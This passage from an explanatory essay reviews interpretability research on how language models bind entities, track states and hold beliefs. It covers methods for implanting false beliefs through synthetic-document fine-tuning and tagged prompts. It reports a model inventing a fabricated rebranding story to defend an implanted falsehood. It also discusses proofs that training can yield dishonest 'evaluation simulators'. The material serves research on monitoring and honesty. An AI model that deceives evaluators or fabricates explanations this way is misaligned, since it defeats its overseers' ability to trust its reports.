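"The doctor treats the nurse" is the sum of the first two products, (1, 0, 0, 1), and "The nurse treats the doctor" is the sum of the last two, (0, 1, 1, 0). We can also recover who did what. The first and third numbers belong to the agent. They are (1, 0) for the first sentence, the vector for "doctor", and (0, 1) for the second, the vector for "nurse". The drawback is that the products are large. If entity vectors have 1,000 numbers and role vectors have 10, each product has 10,000.

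A transformer keeps a separate activation for every token, so it can label each token instead of packing the whole sentence into one vector.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such labels. They gave models short passages that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model assigns an abstract identifier to each pair, in effect "pair 0" and "pair 1", and adds a vector for it at both the name and the country:

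- Alice: f(Alice) + b(0)
- France: g(France) + c(0)
- Bob: f(Bob) + b(1)
- Thailand: g(Thailand) + c(1)

Here f and g give the vectors for the words, and b and c give the vectors for the identifiers. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches his. This works because the four activations stay at separate positions; adding them together would lose the pairing, as with the doctor and the nurse.

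The experimenters estimated the difference between the second and first identifiers, b(1) − b(0), by averaging over many passages. Adding this difference at the first name and subtracting it at the second should swap the two people's identifiers without changing who they are. In LLaMA 30b, this swap reduced accuracy on the original pairs from at least 99% to at most 1%. Swapping the countries' identifiers instead had almost the same effect. When the experimenters swapped both, the identifiers matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors in place of the estimated difference had almost no effect on accuracy.

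Changing the positions of the names or countries also had little effect, so the model wasn't just matching the first name with the first country. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the two families they studied, but models solved one question-answering task in a different way.

One identifier per pair isn't enough when each entity has several relations. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used longer passages, in which each person might have both a birthplace and a current home. It found that the activation at each answer word contains two numbers, one for the order in which the passage introduced the entity and one for the order in which it introduced the relation. Plotting these for Llama3-8B-Instruct gives a grid. If Sean comes first and Jose second, and birthplaces come before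 homes, the word for Jose's current home belongs in cell (2, 2).

Dai and colleagues then moved a word's activation across the grid while asking the model for that word. The model's score for the word was highest when the activation was in the word's own cell, and declined smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing the activations within the grid's subspace reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect. Shifting an index by one made the model favour the answer from the neighbouring cell.

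The grid is an example of structure that doesn't determine content. "Second relation of the second entity" could mean that Jose lives in Berlin or that a brush was designed in France. A researcher can't tell which without the words of the passage or the parts of the activations that represent them.

### Assembling propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, combined the two kinds of information. They first needed a way to tell from two words' activations whether the words belong together. They took a passage about two people, erased the identifiers by moving each pair of identifier vectors to its midpoint, and confirmed that the model's answers were then no better than chance. Next, they calculated which small changes, made to a name and a country together, would restore the right answer. About 50 of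 the 5,120 activation dimensions were enough to capture the effect. These dimensions form the binding subspace, and the similarity of two activations within it indicates whether their words belong together.

A propositional probe first uses four simple probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods in the passage. It then matches each country, occupation or food to the name most similar to it in the binding subspace. Finally, it produces a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), choosing the relation by the type of word, because a country in these passages is always where someone lives. This lets a few hundred word vectors cover a much larger number of propositions.

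The researchers fitted the probes to simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. Each passage contained six facts about two people. The table shows how often each method reported exactly those six, and the overlap, which is the number of propositions that are both reported and true, divided by the number that are reported, true or both. A probe that reports five true propositions and one false one has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. For comparison, the researchers asked the model about each fact.

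| Passages | Probe, all six right | Probe, overlap | Model's answers, all six right | Model's answers, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33. A method that found all the words but gave every fact to the same person would have the same overlap, 3/9, because it would get three of the six facts right. So matching words to people depends almost entirely on the binding subspace. The subspace is less reliable with three people, because the similarities didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

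In the last two rows, the probe and the model's answers disagree. In the fourth row, each passage starts with "Always answer the opposite". In the fifth, the experimenters had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish text, as an attacker might. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a passage faithfully even when their answers don't reflect it. In both cases, the experimenters had told or trained the model to answer wrongly, so these results mainly show that the probe doesn't just predict the model's next answer.

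A third comparison used passages about men and women in stereotypical and unstereotypical jobs. The model's answers were more accurate when the passage matched the stereotype. The probe had a weaker form of the same bias, so some of the error may arise when the model links the words, before it starts to answer.

### Storing a state or working it out

The passages so far describe a fixed situation. If the situation changes, a model could update its representation after each event or work out the current state only when asked about it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a probe that predicted the final contents of a set of beakers from the models' representations of the words that first introduced them. This was possible because the models, BART and T5, have an encoder that processes the whole text at once, so the representations of early words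 could reflect later events. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that tests of models' predictions gave different results from such probes, suggesting that the models either didn't represent the state or didn't use it.

Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation at an early word can't reflect what comes later. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then the words "Box 1 contains the". If CodeLlama-13B had kept track of every object's location, the activation at the last word should reveal those locations. Probes for the locations of objects mentioned in the text were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only detected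 whether an object was in Box 1 were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

After it sees the question, the model seems to gather everything relevant to Box 1 at once. Tang and colleagues found no sign that it works through the changes one at a time, with earlier states appearing in earlier layers. They also report that the model handles removal by tagging the object as something not to mention, and that the tag applies to every box. The tag could therefore wrongly suppress a peach in Box 3 after someone takes a different peach out of Box 1. They predicted several failures from this mechanism, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

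Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion from a different task. The text says that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, then swaps the contents of R and S. The model should then answer "sock" when asked what Box R contains. It fetched the information about the sock directly from the sock's first mention. If it had updated its representation of the boxes after the swap, that information should have passed through the updated boxes. The model appears instead to keep the original pairs, detect when asked that R has been swapped with S, and look up what S originally contained.

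In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the units that move information between positions, were enough for the model to answer correctly 89% of the time. When the experimenters changed which positions one group of these heads drew information from, the model's score for "rabbit" rose sharply.

These findings suggest that checking a language model's picture of the world for consistency may be difficult. Researchers could read the Othello networks' board after every move, but a language model may have no complete picture to read after the swap. A propositional probe that relied only on the opening sentences would presumably indicate that Box R still contains the rabbit, even though the model would answer correctly. And if the model works out the contents of each box only when asked, its answers about two boxes come from separate calculations, so they could contradict each other even if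 no single state contains the contradiction.

### A workspace of concepts

Some monitoring methods extract words from a model's activations instead of propositions. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a small part of the residual stream that they call a verbalizable workspace. For every token in the vocabulary, their method finds the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token later. A person can see what the model is processing at any moment by reading the words for the few most active directions. These directions account for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations, but swapping concepts within them changes what the model says.

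A list of words has the same weakness as a sum of vectors. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "The user plans to deceive the model" would produce much the same list, and only one of them should worry a developer. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace also records roles. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this with sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. They varied who acted, who came first and how the sentence was built, so that word order alone wouldn't give the answer away. They then fitted linear probes for the role to different parts of the activation at the end of the sentence:

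| Source of the probe's input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Residual stream without the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives 50%. The random subspace serves as a comparison because a probe given fewer dimensions usually does worse. The workspace did slightly worse than even the random subspace, and more flexible probes didn't close the gap.

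The high figures in the first row come from probes fitted and tested on the same pairs of words. When Dawlah and colleagues fitted a probe to two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 28% at the end of the sentence, well below chance, and was between 59% and 64% at the word for the person. The residual stream therefore records who treated whom, but these probes didn't find one direction that represents "agent" for every pair.

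Another test used steering. In Gemma-3-12B, a push along a role direction could raise the chance of naming a given person as the agent from 50% to about 72%, and a push the other way could lower it to about 27%. But the push worked much the same whether that person was the agent or the patient, and it affected binding no more than a similar push for someone the sentence didn't mention, so it changed the answer without changing which person was bound to which role. This is only weak evidence that the workspace plays no part in binding. A separate check, which should have swapped one person for another in the workspace, failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

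Finally, the experimenters removed the ten most active workspace directions. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the word for the person reduced accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but the model could still identify which person matched a description. Removing a random subspace did almost no damage. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only instruction-tuned model and the larger of the two Gemma models, so either property could explain the difference. Its result also shows that part of an activation can matter for binding even when a probe can hardly read the roles from it. A monitor that displays only the list of words would not show the roles in any of the three models.

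### Phrases and inferences

A model can also represent a combination and still fail to use it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' answers with their internal states on questions about adjectives and nouns. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. Similarly, a new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. The study tested 12 models, with a basic version, an instruction-tuned version and a larger version from each of four families.

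The models' scores varied widely. On questions like the one about the thief, the 7B version of LLaMA 2 scored 78 out of 100 and its instruction-tuned version scored 18. Probes on the same kind of questions stayed above chance in every model family and varied much less between versions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably form compositional representations but don't reliably turn them into correct answers.

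Some of that gap may come from the questions. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on the test with red cars and small elephants. The scoring method gives 33.33 to a model that answers every question the same way, if half the correct answers are "yes". Three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on the other test, which was the top score. These models probably weren't distinguishing between the questions, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they understand adjectives.

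The probes had an advantage too, because the researchers fitted them to labelled examples. A probe could do well by learning that "alleged" usually blocks the inference, without using any representation of "alleged thief" as a whole. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models use what the probes detect. Editing the representation of the phrase and checking whether the inference changes would test this better.

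### Representing a proposition and accepting it

In the passages for the propositional probes, the experimenters chose each person's country, job and food at random. Carol was no more likely to live in Italy than in Japan, and a good probe reads either equally well. A test of compositionality should require this. A network that could represent only the propositions it accepted would fail, because it couldn't build "Paris is in Peru" from the parts it already uses for "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in Peru".

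The formula for tree reconstruction error does not depend on whether an input is true. For example, one vector for each of 100 names and 100 countries is enough to build 10,000 propositions about who lives where. If each person lives in one country, only 100 of these propositions are true, but a model could get a perfect score while accepting any 100 of them, or none. For the same reason, small trained networks that give each independent part of their world its own subspace pass the test regardless of which state each part is in.

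Failing a test like this can tell us more about belief than passing it. If no state anywhere in a network differed between "The model plans to deceive the user" and "The user plans to deceive the model", the network couldn't believe one without believing the other. But a failure in one subspace doesn't show that the whole network lacks such a state. In the workspace results, the roles were readable elsewhere in the same activations.

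When a propositional probe disagrees with a model's answers, the probe may not be showing what the model believes, because a model can represent what a passage says without accepting it. For example, it can represent a character's belief that the Earth is flat without sharing that belief. Feng and colleagues describe the propositions as the model's beliefs about the passage, whereas the earlier work on identifiers uses "believes" only as shorthand for how a model answers.

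The probe as built can't draw this distinction. It can't output a denial, so if a passage said that Greg had never lived in Peru, the probe could only output LivesIn(Greg, Peru) or leave Peru out. A more capable version might include "not" and so represent more propositions, but it would still need a separate sign of whether the model accepts them.

Researchers could look for a sign that the model accepts a passage as true by presenting the same passage as a news report, a rumour and a known lie. The links between Greg, Peru and his job should be the same in all three. Some other part of the activations might change with the framing. If editing that part also changed whether the model relied on the passage when it booked Greg a flight home, that part would be a better candidate than the binding subspace for representing acceptance.

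## Models given a belief on purpose

To find a sign that a model accepts a statement, researchers need cases in which they already know what it accepts. Ordinary truths are poor test cases because a probe that gives "Cakes bake at 350°F" a high value could be tracking the truth, common opinion or the model's own belief. Researchers can separate the model's belief from the truth by training it to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. If the training works, they can check whether structural and internal measures give similar results for this false belief and for the model's ordinary knowledge.

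### Wrong answers on cue

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) taught models to give wrong answers without trying to change what the models believed. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training data contained the right answer when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and a systematic mistake when the name Bob appeared. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so he accepted 34 + 25 = 69 and rejected 59.

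The researchers fitted probes to prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe fitted to Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the right answer or the model's answer, because the two are the same there, but they differ in Bob's prompts. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly followed the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give.

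The hardest test used probes fitted to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Scored against the truth, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the ones used for fitting, the best method recovered 89%.

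CCS recovered 54% of the gap on the hardest test. It needs no labels, so it can use Bob's questions too. Fitting it to all the questions should have helped, but it reduced the figure to 15%. In one model, Mistral-7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced CCS's score from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

These models could represent the right answer while giving a different one. But the same fine-tuning had taught them Alice's answers, so the results fit a feature for what Alice would say just as well as they fit a feature for the truth. Some prompts asked whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the Northern hemisphere, and the correct answer to that question can be wrong about the city. The models could therefore learn to give Bob's answers without becoming mistaken themselves.

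### Teaching a falsehood with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to change the belief itself, mainly through synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the falsehood is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then plans, writes and revises them, producing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers then train the model under study on these documents as they would on any other text.

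Half of the training data consists of ordinary web pages, and each synthetic document starts with a fixed tag that the model isn't trained to produce. Without these precautions, the trained models tended to bring up the falsehood in unrelated conversations.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two methods that need less compute. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a model reads before a conversation) and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of one layer so that the activation for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, leads to a new answer. AlphaEdit handles one short claim at a time, so they broke each description into separate sentences.

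Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one falsehood at a time. The 24 falsehoods varied in plausibility:

| Kind of falsehood | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | Turmoil in Syria in December 2024 left Assad in power |
| Event before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
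| Egregious error | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

### Generality, robustness and internal representation

Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth", or how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. To test *generality*, they gave models tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

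Prompted models and document-trained models both used the falsehood widely, though egregious falsehoods carried over less well to practical tasks. Directly edited models mostly didn't use the falsehood. With the total number of documents fixed at 40,000, adding more kinds of document hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved the answers to indirect ones. Some of that improvement may come from models repeating the documents rather than making inferences, because the documents state some of the falsehood's consequences.

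To test *robustness*, the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the false claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but document-trained models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model. Extra reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about an implanted claim, it changed its position in at most about 10% of cases.

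To test *internal representation*, the researchers fitted a truth probe to 200 ordinary statements and applied it to pairs of statements, one asserting the implanted falsehood and the other the truth it replaced. The implant passed if the probe classified the falsehood as true and the truth as false. Most falsehoods passed, apart from the most egregious, whether they were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. The probe therefore did not distinguish claims that the models would defend when challenged from claims that they would drop.

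In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in the same way, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They included the implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic training. They fitted the probe to 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. After document training, this adversarial probe missed all the falsehoods about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but it separated the less plausible falsehoods from truths.

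Slocum and colleagues call the falsehoods that escaped detection "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. That claim is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the test used only one layer and one way of fitting a probe. The later events were also easy cases. The researchers had started from surprising real events, so even a model that hadn't been trained on the invented alternatives often rated them as more likely.

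More plausible falsehoods were also easier to implant in general. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between falsehoods on most measures. Models typically came to believe a falsehood after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Egregious claims needed more, and even then a model could treat them as true in one task and false in another. The model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

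### False facts in the prompt

Document training takes a separate run for each falsehood. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many falsehoods, and before each document they put the tag containing its falsehood. Then they put new falsehoods in the tag and asked the model questions about them.

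A model can act on a claim in its prompt without believing it, and is probably doing so if it writes "the provided facts say". Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the claim and never attribute it to the prompt, including in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the untrained model, 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after training on 10,000. After similar training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claim in about 90% of its responses, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

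Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its responses, to discourage the model from mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, and on some tests the model matched models trained on documents about a single falsehood. But the training rewarded almost the same thing that the belief rate measures, and they acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source.

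They also looked inside the models with the method behind the workspace experiments, which extracts words from activations. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong" just after the model had read the tagged claim:

| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | True | 0.007 |
| Untrained | False | 0.534 |
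| Trained on documents about one falsehood | That falsehood | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one falsehood | Other falsehoods | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | False | 0.013 |

The document-trained models still reacted to falsehoods they hadn't learned, but the model trained on tagged claims reacted to none of them. Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that this model isn't privately rejecting what it reads in the tag.

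Their control experiment allows another explanation. When they put false statements from a different collection in the prompt, the trained models had a count of 0.31 to 0.34 without the tag and 0.01 or less with the statements inside it. The models may believe whatever is in the tag, or the tag may stop them from using words that signal disagreement without changing what they take to be true.

An ordinary model mostly uses a false fact in its prompt without adopting it. Training can make the model treat such a fact much more like its own knowledge, but Sutradhar and Roger found that the resulting belief is less resistant to challenge than one produced by training on documents about that fact. They don't claim that their models believe tagged statements about the models' own situation.

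### Consistent, well integrated and false

A plausible falsehood that passes all these tests shows that consistency doesn't guarantee truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that one could flip a probe's answer to a single question without changing the probe's loss. Document training makes that kind of flip in a working model and also changes many of the answers that follow from it. Correct labels on other topics don't prevent this. Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on ordinary facts, and it still classified the implanted falsehoods as true.

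A model can also protect a falsehood by inventing a second one to explain away a contradiction. One of Sutradhar and Roger's models had read in the tag that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that, according to Apple's own history, the company began in Cupertino in 1976, the model replied that the confusion came from a 2006 rebranding, which it had made up.

Even a broad set of checks may miss a false belief if the belief conflicts with little else the model knows. An inverse cube law, one of the egregious falsehoods, conflicts with much of physics, and models taught it did badly under scrutiny. But very little else depends on how Kansas voted in one referendum, and the implanted version of that result is hard to catch. Little else depends on whether a particular diamond is still in its vault, so a false belief about that may also be hard to catch.

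### When an implanted belief fails a check

Whether a failed check shows that a belief was shallow depends on what made it fail. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the adversarial probe into features and find out what it had learned. Some features concerned false statements or hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to whether something was normal or surprising. Words for surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than on ordinary web pages. The probe may therefore have detected the style of the documents from which the model learned a claim, which wouldn't show that the model disbelieved the claim.

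Giving way to evidence isn't a reliable sign of a shallow belief either. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models often abandoned the falsehood. But a similar search result supporting the falsehood moved the original model about as far in the other direction, even though it knew the truth, so by this standard its ordinary knowledge would be shallow too. Implanted beliefs need to be compared with genuine beliefs that face similar counterevidence, as in this comparison of the two kinds of model.

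Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to examine its own reasoning. They also created situations in which acting on the falsehood would cause real harm. There, the pretending model abandoned subtle falsehoods and false past events much more often than the document-trained models did. Someone who is only pretending knows about the harm and has a reason to stop, while someone who sincerely believes the falsehood doesn't know that acting on it will cause harm.

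The model that both used and rejected the inverse cube law is harder to classify. It may have kept its old belief and learned a new way of answering physics problems, or it may have two conflicting beliefs that different questions bring out. Calling the new belief shallow describes this mixed behaviour but doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What the model was taught and what it believes

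This approach assumes that researchers know what a model believes because they know what they taught it. Experiments show that this assumption can fail in several ways. Models learned to give wrong answers to Bob's prompts, but the right answers could still be read from their activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with instructions that identified a set of claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the instructions were removed, the model no longer appeared to believe the claims.

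Yet a warning alone didn't have this effect. When the researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying its contents were false, the models still adopted all but the egregious falsehoods. The models could recognise the warning when asked, so either they didn't apply it during training or it didn't stop them from adopting the false claims. A researcher who looked only at the training data would probably expect the two experiments to have the same result.

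Training a model to believe one falsehood can also unintentionally make it more credulous about other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. Models trained on documents about a single unrelated falsehood gave it an average probability of 0.343.

Documents about a world where cakes bake at 450°F also describe bakers who say so, so training on them could change the model's view of baking, its view of what people believe, or both. If a truth probe then classifies 450°F as correct, it might still be tracking what people would say, as an evaluation simulator does. Testing for this would require documents in which 450°F is correct but nearly everyone, including the experts, mistakenly believes the right temperature is 350°F. A probe for the model's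 own belief should then point to 450°F, while an evaluation simulator should point to 350°F.

It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that a model believes what it was taught, but researchers have to check that the training worked. The check is circular if it uses the same measure that they want to validate. Sutradhar and Roger made a limited attempt to avoid this problem by comparing the count of falsity words with behaviour. They challenged models twice about each of 80 tagged falsehoods. The untrained model, which had the highest count, maintained the falsehood in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained on tagged documents and 55% after reinforcement learning. Models with lower counts maintained the falsehoods more often.

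The comparison worked less well for individual claims. In the model trained only on documents, the count of falsity words had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model kept a given falsehood. After reinforcement learning, which the researchers used to make the model's responses look like belief, the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to drop claims with more falsity words more often.

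## What answers and actions reveal about internal models

Sutradhar and Roger used behaviour to check a measurement they had made inside a model, but behaviour is also evidence on its own. If a system chooses well in enough different situations, researchers can prove that its choices contain a model of its surroundings and can sometimes work out that model without looking inside the network.

### Recovering a model from choices

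Suppose an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it earns 1 point if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't, and leaving it at home earns nothing. Rain never follows a clear morning, and it follows a cloudy one with probability p. The agent can't see the sky, but a researcher tells it what share q of mornings are cloudy. It should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain, qp, is above 0.5. The researcher raises q from 0 towards 1, and the agent starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.625. If the agent is choosing well, 0.625p = 0.5, so the researcher can infer that p = 0.8 without looking at the sky or inside the agent.

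Richens and Everitt prove a general result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They measure an agent's regret, the expected utility (here, points) it loses compared with the best possible policy. If an agent's regret stays low under a large set of changes to its environment, its policies are enough to recover an approximate causal model of that environment. The errors in the model's probabilities shrink in proportion to the regret, and if the regret is zero, the model is exact. An umbrella agent that loses at most 0.05 points a day could switch anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, which puts the estimate of p between 0.76 and 0.84.

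The theorem requires the agent to have a policy for every change, as if someone told it what had changed. The best policy must also depend on the environment. If carrying an umbrella had no downside, the agent would always carry one, and its choices would never reveal p. Finally, the agent's action must not affect anything in the environment except its own utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory.

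The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. An agent that keeps its utility high through many disturbances has to account for what causes that utility, what causes those causes, and so on. If the SmartVault's utility depends on what the camera shows, the diamond's location is one of the causes, so a system that performed well through every kind of break-in would have to model that location.

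Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, use a variety of goals instead of a variety of changes. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent sees the environment's full state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is to reach certain states, either at the next step or eventually. These goals form sequences, and the number of goals in a sequence is its depth. Richens and colleagues show that an agent with low regret on enough of these sequences must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that deeper sequences require a more accurate model.

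A simplified case shows why the depth of a goal matters. A lever opens a door with an unknown probability, and an agent has to bet on whether it will work at most k times in n pulls or more than k times. A capable agent bets on the likelier outcome, so the k at which it switches bets is close to the expected number of successes. If the probability is ½, the share of successes in 100 pulls typically varies by about 5 percentage points, and an agent that makes small mistakes could switch anywhere in roughly that range. With 10,000 pulls, the range shrinks to 0.5 points. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives the same rate for the general theorem, an error of order 1/√n for goals of depth n. It also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information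 to compute a model.

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone could compute the model from the agent's policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025), another version of the same paper, describes the policy as encoding everything needed to simulate the environment. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would meet this definition, so the theorems don't show that a network has an internal state for p, or that a probe could find one. They also apply only to agents that do well across a very wide range of situations. The taxi networks that implied impossible streets don't contradict them, because those networks planned many invalid routes once detours took them off familiar paths.

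### Truthful, honest or simulating the evaluator

An agent can model the world accurately and still not report what it models. Friedl and colleagues, whose impossibility result came up earlier, make this precise with an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about the measurements. But sunshine is a *latent* variable for them, meaning they can't observe it directly and must infer it.

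Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value, and *honest* if it gives the value the agent itself considers most probable. An evaluation simulator gives the evaluator's best guess. Suppose the sun shone on a day with some rain. The developers think rain rules out sunshine, so they would guess that the sun didn't shine. The agent has learned about sunny showers and gives sunshine a probability of 70%. Asked whether the sun shone, it answers "yes" if it is honest and "no" if it is an evaluation simulator. On an overcast day with identical measurements, "yes" would still be honest but no longer truthful, while the simulator's "no" would happen to be truthful.

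Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. If the agent is in a position to guess a variable correctly, its best guess is always right once it is capable enough. The proof uses the 2024 result that the agent's probabilities approach the true ones as its regret falls. Being in a position to guess correctly means that the agent's observations make one value certain, so that value's true probability is 1. Once the agent's error is below ½, it considers that value the most likely. This condition is so strong that a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time doesn't meet it, and neither would a reporter inferring sunshine from rainfall and wind.

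Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, meaning mistakes the agent can predict from what it observes. As in the earlier example of mislabelled code, the best policy repeats those mistakes, so every agent that is optimal in training is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Better training makes dishonesty more likely, because a less capable agent might answer honestly when it fails to predict the mistakes.

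Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then get the same reward throughout training, like the two reporters in the SmartVault. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Real training could have a bias towards honesty that makes the simulator unlikely, but the developers couldn't learn this from the rewards.

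The simulator is at least as competent as the honest agent. In the proof, Friedl and colleagues construct it with a correct model of the whole environment, and it matches the evaluator as well as possible everywhere. The theorems about competence therefore apply to both agents. They support the claim that a capable system has the information about the diamond, but they don't establish what the system will say about the diamond.

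Theorem 5.2 doesn't cover inspecting the network, because it concerns strategies that can't tell the two agents apart. A developer who reads the agents' internal states might find a difference and train for the honest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. But a simulator could represent both its own guess about the sunshine and its prediction of her verdict. She would again have to tell these apart, and neither correct labels nor the rule for negation can solve that problem.

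Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent has beliefs in the form of a causal model, with the same variables the developers ask about, so their theorems can't show that a language model has such beliefs. Researchers have to investigate that by examining how the model's answers fit together.

### Asking for a probability in two ways

One test uses the law of total probability, which applies when we can reach an event X through several possibilities z:

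P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

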